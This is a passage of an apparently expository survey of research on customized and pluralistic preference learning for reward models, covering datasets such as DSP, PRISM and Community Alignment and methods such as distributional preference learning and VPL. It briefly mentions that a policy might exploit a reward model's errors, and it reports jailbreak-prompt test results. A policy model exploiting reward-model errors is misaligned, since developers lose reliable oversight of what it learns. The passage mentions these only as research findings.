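The case for the imitation loss is weaker. Cheng and colleagues conclude from accuracy curves recorded during training that μ = 0.1 preserves general ability much better while barely reducing customized accuracy. By the end of training, customized accuracy is still barely reduced, but the benefit to general ability has largely disappeared. Accuracy on three of the four general test sets differs by less than 0.1 points from the results without the imitation loss, and accuracy on GPT-4-LLM is 0.8 points lower. Setting μ to 1 recovers about half the accuracy lost on helpfulness but lowers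 customized accuracy by four points. On these figures, μ = 0.1 helps little unless developers stop training early.

General training itself had a much larger effect. When Cheng and colleagues skipped it and trained LLaMA-7B directly on DSP, the models averaged 54% on helpfulness and 49% on harmlessness, close to guessing. A developer who trains a model only on customized preferences of this kind can't expect it to learn general ones too.

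The small losses may also be partly due to a low learning rate. The training commands in the experiment's code repository, *Learning Customized Human Preferences*, set a rate of one ten-millionth for the customized stage, whereas the paper gives a rate ten times higher for both stages. If the published results came from those commands, the customized stage changed the parameters only in very small steps, which would limit forgetting regardless of the loss function.

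### Whose preferences were these?

Each label records which role ChatGPT was playing, on the assumption that people prefer answers in the voice of their own occupation. No researcher, manager, entertainer or writer compared the answers. The "I love" instruction shows that the assumption can be weak. In the researcher role, ChatGPT wrote about exploring new places with friends, and in the manager role, it wrote about time with family and close friends. Neither sentence is better suited to a researcher or a manager, but each is treated as the correct answer in its own domain.

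Even when the voices differ clearly, a person's occupation does not necessarily determine which one they prefer. Asked to describe the economic system of the United States, the talk-show host compared it to a sandwich, but a real host preparing to interview an economist might well prefer the researcher's account. Cheng and colleagues' role descriptions mainly change how an answer sounds, whereas the setting in their film example changes what the answer should cover.

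A reward model can therefore score well on DSP by recognizing a style. The best evidence is a fifth reward model, which Cheng and colleagues trained to rank the original Alpaca answer above the four role-played ones. This "normal" domain corresponds to no group of people, yet the model's accuracy on it was 92%, higher than for any of the four occupations. Its accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell from 91% to 33%. The prompts there are also Alpaca instructions, so the model had probably learned to reward whatever distinguishes GPT-3's answers, perhaps their brevity, even when the answer with those features was the worse one.

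The differences among the occupations also fit this explanation. Entertainment had the highest accuracy of the four, and its answers are the easiest to read, averaging 65 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text. Academy and Business had the lowest accuracies, and their answers average 51 and 53. Length can't explain much of the difference, because the average answer length for all four is between 137 and 145 words.

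Recognizing style has some use, since many customized preferences are about style, and it would be enough for a user who has asked for poetic answers. But it doesn't show that a reward model has learned what managers value. A small test with real managers would have been more informative on that point than thousands of additional ChatGPT labels. Cheng and colleagues partly acknowledge this limitation, describing their work as a "prior simulation" of customized preference learning.

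They also did not use the reward model's scores to train or steer a policy, so the losses in general accuracy are hard to interpret. A drop of a few points might hardly matter in use, or a policy might exploit the cases where the customized model had become less accurate.

In *BAPO*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) trained policies on the DSP data, using the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training on the Literature & Art preferences substantially lowered the model's accuracy on a set of science questions. Training on the Academy preferences lowered it less and improved the model's results on a test of honesty. How much customization harms a model's other abilities therefore depends on which preference the developer chooses, as it did for Cheng and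 colleagues' reward models.

Lee and colleagues found a likely cause. DPO made the rejected answers less probable, as intended, but it also lowered the probability of the answer that the model would have given before customization. They call this the base response. Their remedy is an extra loss,

anchor loss = max(0, log(p_before(base response) / p_now(base response))),

which is zero unless the base response has become less probable. With this term, scores on knowledge tests remained close to their starting values across the different preferences. Both this method and the imitation loss ask the model to keep certain text probable. Cheng and colleagues chose the customized answer for that purpose, whereas Lee and colleagues chose the answer from before customization, which is a more direct way to protect what the model already knew.

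### A scenario with human labels

In *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) at IIT Bombay and the Indian online retailer Flipkart used human labels to study a narrower scenario, in which a language model summarizes customers' reviews of a product. They argued that a reward model has to suit its task, since invention may be welcome in creative writing but not in answers to factual questions. They also argued that nobody can collect tens of thousands of labels for every task.

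Their reward model never reads the summary directly. After discussions with experts from an e-commerce platform, they settled on seven properties of a good summary:

- coverage of the product's aspects
- coverage of the reviewers' opinions
- faithfulness to those opinions
- relevance
- conciseness
- freedom from invented content
- correct language

A general-purpose language model, Mistral-7B, reads the reviews and the summary and scores each property from 0 to 5. A small neural network then turns the seven scores into one reward. Only this network learns from the preference pairs, using the usual ranking loss.

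The design explains why 940 pairs were enough, when the smallest public preference dataset was about 21 times as large. An ordinary reward model has to learn from the pairs which features of a text matter, but this one only has to learn how much weight to give seven features that people have already chosen. The design also let Nath and colleagues inspect the model by changing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on the reward. Invented content had the largest effect, which matched the reasons annotators gave for rejecting summaries.

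They then trained a policy with the reward model. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to those of the best previous system 68% of the time. The DSP experiment went no further than measuring pairwise accuracy.

The three "domain experts" who provided the human labels were language-technology researchers aged 24 to 30 with publications on opinion summarization, rather than shoppers or sellers, so they were a narrower group than the term suggests. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two choices were equally common, they would have agreed on about 81% of pairs, more than either group of InstructGPT annotators. A clear task and a shared profession probably both helped.

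It is also uncertain how much the preference labels contributed. Nath and colleagues trained another policy without them, using the plain average of the seven scores as the reward. On a revised benchmark of Amazon reviews, this policy scored 18.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, while the version trained with the labels scored 19.2. The version trained with labels did better in the human evaluation, but on ROUGE-L most of the benefit must have come from choosing the right properties.

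Most of those properties are quite general, since anyone reading a summary of reviews wants it to be accurate, relevant and grammatical. The customized part is mainly each property's weight in this scenario. This makes the case easier than the one Cheng and colleagues had in mind, because nobody had to decide between shoppers who want opposite things. The reward model would also fail to capture any preference that the seven properties leave out, such as a taste for humor.

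*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces CreativePreferences, a much larger dataset of judgments made within domains. It contains 317 million preference judgments about 2.8 million texts. It covers seven domains, including creative writing, humor, mathematics and coding, in which people such as editors, juries and voters judge the work. This comes closer to what Cheng and colleagues were trying to simulate, because it records what a field actually rewards. Like any pooled label, a field's judgment can still hide disagreements among its members.

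### "General first" on a larger scale

Cheng and colleagues had fewer than 200,000 general preference pairs. For this stage, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team collected 15 million pairs in *WorldPM*. The pairs came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one. They trained reward models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and tracked the ranking loss on several kinds of test during training.

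More data improved models of every size on adversarial tests, in which the worse answer reads well but contains a planted error or misses the point. On objective tests, such as mathematics and programming problems with verifiable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the smallest improved on none. On subjective tests, where people or GPT-4 had chosen the better answer, more data didn't help at any size, and the loss soon levelled off and sometimes rose.

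The subjective tests aren't customized in Cheng and colleagues' sense, so the results don't show that scale improves general preferences but not customized ones. One test uses choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. Another uses labels from trained annotators, and a third uses GPT-4's labels. None gives the reward model information about who is judging or for what purpose. If the judges disagree, the tests contain a milder form of the contradiction in the DSP data, and no amount of training can remove it.

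Wang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, a conflict over style. Early in training, their model was right in 82% of cases where voters had preferred the longer answer but only 57% of cases where they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose steadily in the shorter-answer cases and stayed steady in the others. The model was relying less on length, which should be an improvement, but some of the subjective tests reward length. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests. More training data still brought no improvement, so style can be only part of the explanation.

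Two benchmarks with AI judges show the same conflict in practice. Wang and colleagues used Best-of-N sampling, with the reward model choosing from 256 answers to each prompt. On Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, the chosen answers kept improving until the reward model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge selects the best answer from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model's results peaked at 0.6 million pairs. The reward model increasingly favoured shorter answers as it trained, and whether that counted as an improvement depended on the judge.

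WorldPM offers more direct support for training on general data first. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on three smaller preference datasets and compared the results with models that had not first been trained on StackExchange data. With 7,000 pairs for fine-tuning, the StackExchange stage raised the largest model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 69.9% to 77.2%. With 800,000 pairs, the gain was smaller, from 79.4% to 83.0%. On the Chatbot Arena choices, the gains were 1.9 and 0.8 points. General training therefore helps most when later data are scarce, as they normally are for customized preferences. However, the three smaller datasets are also general, so the result applies to a subgroup or a single user only by analogy.

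They conclude that progress on subjective questions depends less on more pre-training data than on better ways to collect labels and model preferences. They also want to minimize the influence of a small number of people's judgments. That makes sense if the goal is a "world preference", but a customized reward model has to learn the judgments of a small number of people.

Other researchers have tried to transfer general preferences to a new domain without collecting labels there. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury train a reward model on a labelled domain while making its internal representation of the new domain resemble that of the labelled one. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the new domain was another language. The method assumes that both domains reward the same things. In the DSP data, each domain reverses the others' labels, so the method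 would remove the differences the reward model is supposed to learn.

In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) replace customized fine-tuning with written instructions. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability that a well-aligned language model gives to an answer, divided by the probability that a less aligned model gives to it. Before computing this ratio, they identify the type of request and add suitable guidelines and examples to the prompt. The method needs no new preference labels, and it improved accuracy within the chosen domains of safety, mathematics and code, and difficult chat requests. It adapts the reward to the task but does not address differences between people, and it requires someone to be able to put the preference into writing.

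Zhao and colleagues use the method closest to the original. They train one reward model on everybody's preferences and then continue training copies of it on each minority group's data. They then train a single model to reproduce, for each training pair, the score gap from the specialized model that fits that pair. This model receives the user's identity and past choices but doesn't need a group label. On the DSP data, this raised accuracy for minority styles from 31.5% to 74.5%, while accuracy for majority styles stayed at about 79%. Two existing methods for personalized reward models had reached only 31% and 34% for the minority, so giving a model information about the user isn't enough when most of the training pairs come from people with other tastes. The test still uses the preferences that ChatGPT supplied in its four roles in 2023.

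## PRISM and Community Alignment: how far people's preferences differ

In the Domain-Specific Preference data, ChatGPT stood in for four groups of people. Two later datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, contain choices by real people and record who made each choice. People disagree a good deal in both datasets, but their country or demographic group seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

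### How PRISM collected its ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. They matched the British and American samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 country studies, with quotas to keep Europeans from dominating. The participants were born in 75 countries, though they still skewed white, Western and educated.

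Each participant first completed a survey about their background and their experience with language models. They described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for an ideal assistant. They also used sliders to rate the importance of language model qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and reflecting the user's values.

Participants then held six live conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community disagree on. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to each later message.

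Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings. They gave participants no guidelines about what makes an answer good. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, and a code links each rating to the survey of the participant who gave it.

### What varied in PRISM

Participants in the survey largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). These ratings suggest a division between general and customized preferences, though they concern abstract qualities rather than particular answers. They also correlated only weakly with what participants said had mattered in their own conversations, perhaps because the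 topics and models varied so much.

Participants' backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion changed the chance of choosing each topic, controlling for the type of conversation. About 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did.

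People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. Among small clusters of similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People within such clusters still had different preferences, so the choice of topic can't explain all the disagreement.

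The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating them. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. These shifts are weak evidence that preferences differ by region, because Kirk and colleagues selected the largest shifts in each region, and random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. Rankings also varied with the subject of conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

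No model was rated highest most of the time. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being rated highest when it appeared beside three others. Random choice would give 25%, so people shared some preferences. The other 55% of cases don't prove that people have stable tastes of their own, since one person may favor different models on different questions.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the American population as a whole did at least as well as when a representative group chose, but non-white Americans did worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

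PRISM makes it hard to compare people's preferences because participants wrote their own prompts. Each prompt therefore has only one rater, so researchers can rarely see two people judge the same answers.

### The survey behind Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies led by researchers at Meta. One is a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The other produced the Community Alignment dataset, which contains choices by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries.

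For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose the best of four short answers to each. The prompts were everyday requests, such as help with stage fright or a wedding toast. One answer was the default response of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three so that two reflected opposite values and one was balanced.

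Seventy percent of the prompts used one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and diversity.

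Zhang and colleagues gave each choice a score of 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. They averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

Language models varied much less. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to compare each response with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

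The paper reports that the English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions, not the share of responses that people liked.

These human scores exclude every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, whereas random choice would give 25%. Americans therefore usually preferred an ordinary model answer to the contrasting alternatives. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values an extra option. Including the cases shifted scores towards self-expression, although many people in each country remained on the survival side.

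Excluding the defaults also leaves few choices per person. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the split was even. If they chose the default at the average rate, fewer than three choices per dimension remain. An average over so few choices varies a lot even among people with identical tastes, so some of the spread between people must be noise.

### Why near-identical answers hide preferences

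Zhang and colleagues argue that similar model answers can hide customized preferences before anyone trains a reward model. Developers usually collect preference pairs by sampling several answers from a model independently, and these answers differ mostly in wording. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off.

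An annotator who thinks an assistant should send the user back to work can't express that preference by choosing among these answers. She still has to pick one, so she chooses based on a minor difference or at random. A reward model can then learn almost nothing from her label about her views on procrastination. Raising the temperature setting makes the choice of words more random, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem, because different words can express the same values.

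A small invented example shows how much information the similarity can hide. Ana and Ben compare two answers, A and B, to the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", which Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration. Ana likes answers that draw on religious faith, and Ben dislikes them just as much. Let s be an answer's religious content, from 0 to 1, and suppose the answers are otherwise equally good. In a Bradley–Terry model, their choices might follow

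P(Ana picks A) = σ(2(s_A − s_B)),

P(Ben picks A) = σ(−2(s_A − s_B)).

Suppose both answers offer condolences and say that healing takes time, and A adds only a slight religious reference, so that s_A = 0.05 and s_B = 0. Ana picks A 52.5% of the time and Ben 47.5%. A researcher would need about 800 comparisons like this from each person to find a difference of two standard errors between them. If A instead offers comfort through faith and B is entirely secular, the difference in s is 1. Ana then picks A 88% of the time and Ben 12%, and a handful of comparisons is enough to tell them apart.

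On the near-identical answers, Ana and Ben agree about half the time, as two people guessing would, so an observer could easily conclude that they are careless. Low agreement on very similar answers is therefore hard to interpret, because people with opposite values and people with no opinion produce almost the same labels.

### Asking for contrasting answers

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues have one model write all the answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Including one kind of answer then makes another of the same kind less likely, so they call the method negatively correlated sampling. Although the instruction doesn't mention any particular values, the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% on the survey prompts, averaged across models, and the share with a survival-oriented answer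 rose from 30% to 53%. For the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's new answers suggested spending five minutes on the task, while another said that life isn't all about productivity.

They then tested whether a policy could learn values more easily from contrasting answers. They prepared three sets of candidate answers to prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o labelled each set according to one value at a time, and they trained Llama models on the labels. GPT-4o then compared the trained models with the originals. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by an eight-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning and DPO, where 50% means no overall change.

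| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |

The middle column uses PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. Using that many models helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking a single model for contrasting answers. PRISM's participants may therefore have had preferences that they had little chance to show when judging these answers.

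Contrasting answers didn't always help. When the researchers put ten examples in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it, they produced a win rate of 42.8% for survival values, compared with 49.4% for the original PRISM answers. The experiment shows that these values are easier to learn from contrasting answers, but it doesn't measure how strongly people hold them, because GPT-4o supplied all the labels.

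Showing people contrasting answers could also make them look more divided than they are in ordinary use. The popularity of the default Llama answer suggests that many people don't want everyday answers to lean towards particular values. Developers need contrasting answers to find out what users disagree about, but they also need ordinary answers to measure how often those disagreements matter.

In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators chose among three contrasting answers and one default in the first turn of each conversation, and among four contrasting answers in later turns. Annotators wrote some of the prompts, and the researchers supplied others so that many people would judge the same answers. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Annotators explained their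 choices in 44% of cases. Zhang and colleagues told them to rely only on their own opinions rather than guess what the company wanted.

### Countries, groups and individuals

In the YouGov survey, the distributions of scores were similar in all five countries, even though Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions capture large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the prompts were about everyday matters. The World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, and people who disagree about those may still want the same kind of travel advice.

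One large national difference was that Americans chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time, compared with 35% for Indians. Translation or experience with chatbots might explain this gap just as well as values do.

PRISM shows that demographic groups differ on average in the topics they choose. Its simulations show that when one group chooses the model, people outside that group tend to be less satisfied. But neither study's main results include how much better one can predict a person's choice of answer after learning their group, which is the figure most relevant to a reward model. A real average difference between groups can be of little use for this prediction. If 60% of women and 40% of men prefer answer A, and there are equal numbers of women and men, predictions based only on gender will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without it.

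Wu and Bodhwani point out that variation within demographic groups can be substantial, and that narrower groups contain fewer people. Community Alignment's demographically balanced American subset, for example, contains 350 people. If age and gender are independent, only about 28 of them are women aged 55 or over. If half of these women chose answer A, the 95% margin of error would be about ±19 percentage points.

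On this evidence, a person's country or demographic group only weakly predicts which answer they will prefer to an everyday request. It may predict preferences better on contested subjects such as abortion, which the YouGov prompts avoided. Most of the variation is either between people in the same group or between one person's choices on different occasions. These two sources are hard to separate, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy from modelling individual users in either dataset.

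### What personal labels cost

PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay totalled roughly £15,750. They made a median of 19 comparisons each. The median in Community Alignment is 67, still far fewer than the 800 needed to tell Ana and Ben apart if the answers were nearly identical. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Zhang and colleagues also paid for training and quality checks, and removed more than 350 annotators who failed them. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

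In PRISM, participants' stated preferences were poorly correlated with what mattered to them in conversation. This gives little reason to expect a short questionnaire to replace labels, although it would be cheaper.

Researchers also have to decide how to divide a fixed number of labels. They can have many people judge answers to the same prompt, which shows where people disagree, or have each person judge answers to their own questions, which is closer to normal use but makes people harder to compare.

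Privacy is another constraint. A personalized reward model requires data showing which labels came from the same person, and a long series of conversations can identify someone even without a name. Both projects encouraged people to talk about sensitive subjects, including religion, politics and family. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' identities with codes, checked the conversations for identifying details and prohibited users of the data from trying to identify participants, but they acknowledge that risks remain.

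Zhang and colleagues told annotators to leave out names, addresses and anything else that could identify them. This protects people, but it may also remove details that would explain their preferences. The Helpful and Harmless data contain no annotator codes, which removes much of the risk of identifying someone.

### Simulated annotators

A cheaper option is to have a language model read a user profile and predict which of two answers that person would prefer. Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating such synthetic personas as equivalent to a population that researchers have measured. The model may also predict some people's preferences well and others' badly, which its average accuracy can hide.

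Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose using a limited number of human labels to correct this. For each person, they measure how accurately the training labels represent that person's preferences:

U = 1 − (sum of squared errors in the simulated labels) / M,

where M is the number of comparisons for that person. If the simulator gives answer A a 90% chance and the person chooses B, the squared error is 0.81. If the person chooses A, it is 0.01. Buying the human label reduces the error to zero.

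Nobody knows the person's choice before buying the label, so Ding and colleagues use three other language models to estimate the error. Let p be the simulator's probability for A, and μ the average probability from the other three. The expected squared error is then

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

With p = 0.9, this gives 0.09 if the other models also average 0.9, but 0.49 if they average 0.4. A human label therefore looks more useful when the simulator and the other models disagree.

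The value of a label also depends on whose it is. It is approximately proportional to

s × w × (U + ε)^(ρ−1),

where w is a weight that lets a developer favor a chosen group, ε is a small constant, and ρ determines how much priority goes to people whom the simulator represents badly. At ρ = 1, there is no such priority. In their main alternative setting, Ding and colleagues use ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5. If two people have equal weights and their labels would remove the same amount of error, a label from someone with U = 0.6 is then worth about 2.7 times as much as one from someone with U = 0.8. The method buys the most valuable label, updates that person's U and repeats until the budget runs out.

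Ding and colleagues used this setting, gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the people, and obtained true labels for 20% of comparisons. Policies trained on the resulting mixture of true and simulated labels recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap in predictive performance between policies trained only on simulated labels and policies trained only on true ones.

That is a large improvement with a fifth of the labels, but Ding and colleagues collected no new labels from real people in these experiments, and the "true" preferences used to train the policies were synthetic. They also tested the selection method on real people's answers to opinion surveys, but did not train policies on those answers.

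The method also depends on the other models disagreeing with the simulator when it is wrong. They may make the same mistakes, since the 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' survey leaned towards similar values by default. Models can express other values when asked, so a good user profile may reduce the problem. But if the simulator and the other three models all give answer A a 95% chance, the estimated error is less than 0.05. If the person actually prefers B, the true error is about 0.90, and the method would be unlikely to ask for their label.

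## Variational Preference Learning: fitting a reward model to a user

PRISM and Community Alignment record who made each choice, so developers can use them to fit a reward model to individual users. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL). VPL infers a short vector from a few of a user's past choices and uses it to score new answers. It did much better than a pooled reward model on simulated users with opposite tastes, but a later comparison on real people's choices found that a pooled model did better.

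### What a pooled model does with conflicting labels

Suppose that 60% of users always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B. If d is A's score minus B's, the average ranking loss is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d).

This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A gets the higher score for everybody, so pairwise accuracy on this pair can't exceed 60%. The 62.5% limit in the Domain-Specific Preference data has the same cause.

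Larger models may help somewhat. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on diverse preferences and found that the larger ones were better at mitigating the harm. A larger model can perhaps infer more from the prompt about who is asking, but it still can't satisfy two users who give opposite labels to the same pair of responses.

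The labels also don't record how strong each person's preference is. Suppose each member of the majority gains 1 unit from getting A over B, and each member of the minority gains 10 units from getting B over A. Giving everyone A produces an average gain of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and giving everyone B produces 0.4 × 10 = 4. The labels are the same as before, so the pooled model still scores A higher.

Pooled labels carry some information about how strong preferences are, but only when those preferences are weak enough that people sometimes choose the other option. If users choose noisily, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and these gains are their score gaps, the majority picks A only 73% of the time while the minority almost always picks B. A then wins just 44% of comparisons, and the pooled model favors B. If we multiply every gain by five, the majority picks A 99% of the time and the pooled model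 favors A again, although the relative sizes of the gains haven't changed.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a hypothetical example of the harm this can do. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less often. Its answers become slightly better for most users, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

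### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the applicant's income hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input. An annotator's identity, the scenario, or the instruction to judge harmlessness instead of helpfulness can also be hidden context, so the term covers every kind of customized preference that a prompt leaves out.

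They also proved the result that Pitis and colleagues cite, that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count,

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b),

where n is the number of possible answers, the sum runs over every answer b, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons that a wins against b across the whole population. (An answer counts as winning half of its comparisons with itself.) The Borda count is thus an answer's average chance of winning.

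This rule follows the majority when there are only two answers, but it can contradict the majority when there are three. Suppose that 60% of users rank the answers A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C, so B comes first even though 60% of users prefer A to B. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these win rates gives about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B benefits because no user ranks it last. If the developers had never collected C, A would have come first, so the pooled ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers were in the dataset.

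Annotators can also exploit this rule. If the majority in the example falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 0.43 and A wins.

The Borda ranking agrees with average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because income affects the value of information about the grant much more than the value of other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. They consider average benefit an imperfect goal because a model that followed the most intense preferences could end up serving extremists.

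The Borda result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and scores that can take any value. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, discuss rewards that must be a weighted sum of fixed features. If length is the only feature, for example, such a reward can put the longest or the shortest answer first, but never one in between. They cite a proof that a linear reward fitted to preference pairs can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A, which the Borda count never does. Most reward models learn their features during training, so these results don't describe the typical case.

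Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, tries to detect hidden context. It predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. Its loss on a pair is

−log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large s. To summarize a whole dataset, they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest is the spread that they attribute to hidden context.

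On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for both together. Combining the two standards therefore created hidden context that the method could detect without knowing each pair's standard. A second version, which predicts probabilities for a fixed list of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions rank the datasets in the same order, but their values differ too much for r² to be a direct measure of how much people disagree.

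The predicted spread can also make a reward model more cautious. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, an ordinary pooled model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. When the second version ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted score distribution, this fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the pooled model. This is a sensible use of disagreement when one of the answers could hurt someone. When the choice is between a long answer and a short one, a large spread shows only that users differ, and the developer still has to find out which one a particular user wants.

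### How Variational Preference Learning works

VPL treats whatever distinguishes one user from another as a latent vector z, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. Predicting a user's choice takes four steps:

1. VPL takes several labelled pairs from the same user.
2. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a vector that represents the text.
3. An encoder, which is a second network, combines the embeddings and labels into a normal distribution over z. A wide distribution means that the user's choices leave much uncertain.
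4. VPL draws a z from this distribution and attaches it to the embedding of a new answer, and a small network converts the result into a score r(answer, z).

The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to each user separately:

P(A over B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

In the 60/40 example, the encoder can place the two groups in different regions of the latent space. The reward model can then score A far above B in one region and far below it in the other, so the 60% limit no longer applies.

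VPL trains the encoder and the scoring network together by minimizing

loss = −E[log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))] + KL(q(z | user's pairs) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and E is an average over values of z drawn from q, so the first term is the usual ranking loss. In the second term, p(z) is a prior distribution shared by all users, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q departs from it. This term penalizes the encoder for every distinction it makes between users, which discourages it from recording details that don't improve predictions. The loss is the negative of the "evidence lower bound" used in variational inference, which gives the method its name. The bound replaces an exact calculation that would average over every possible z.

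The only information VPL needs about users is which labels came from the same person, so the data can omit names, demographic groups and written profiles. Poddar and colleagues found that with larger datasets they also had to give the encoder several different samples of a user's choices for each new pair, so that it learned to identify the user from any small sample.

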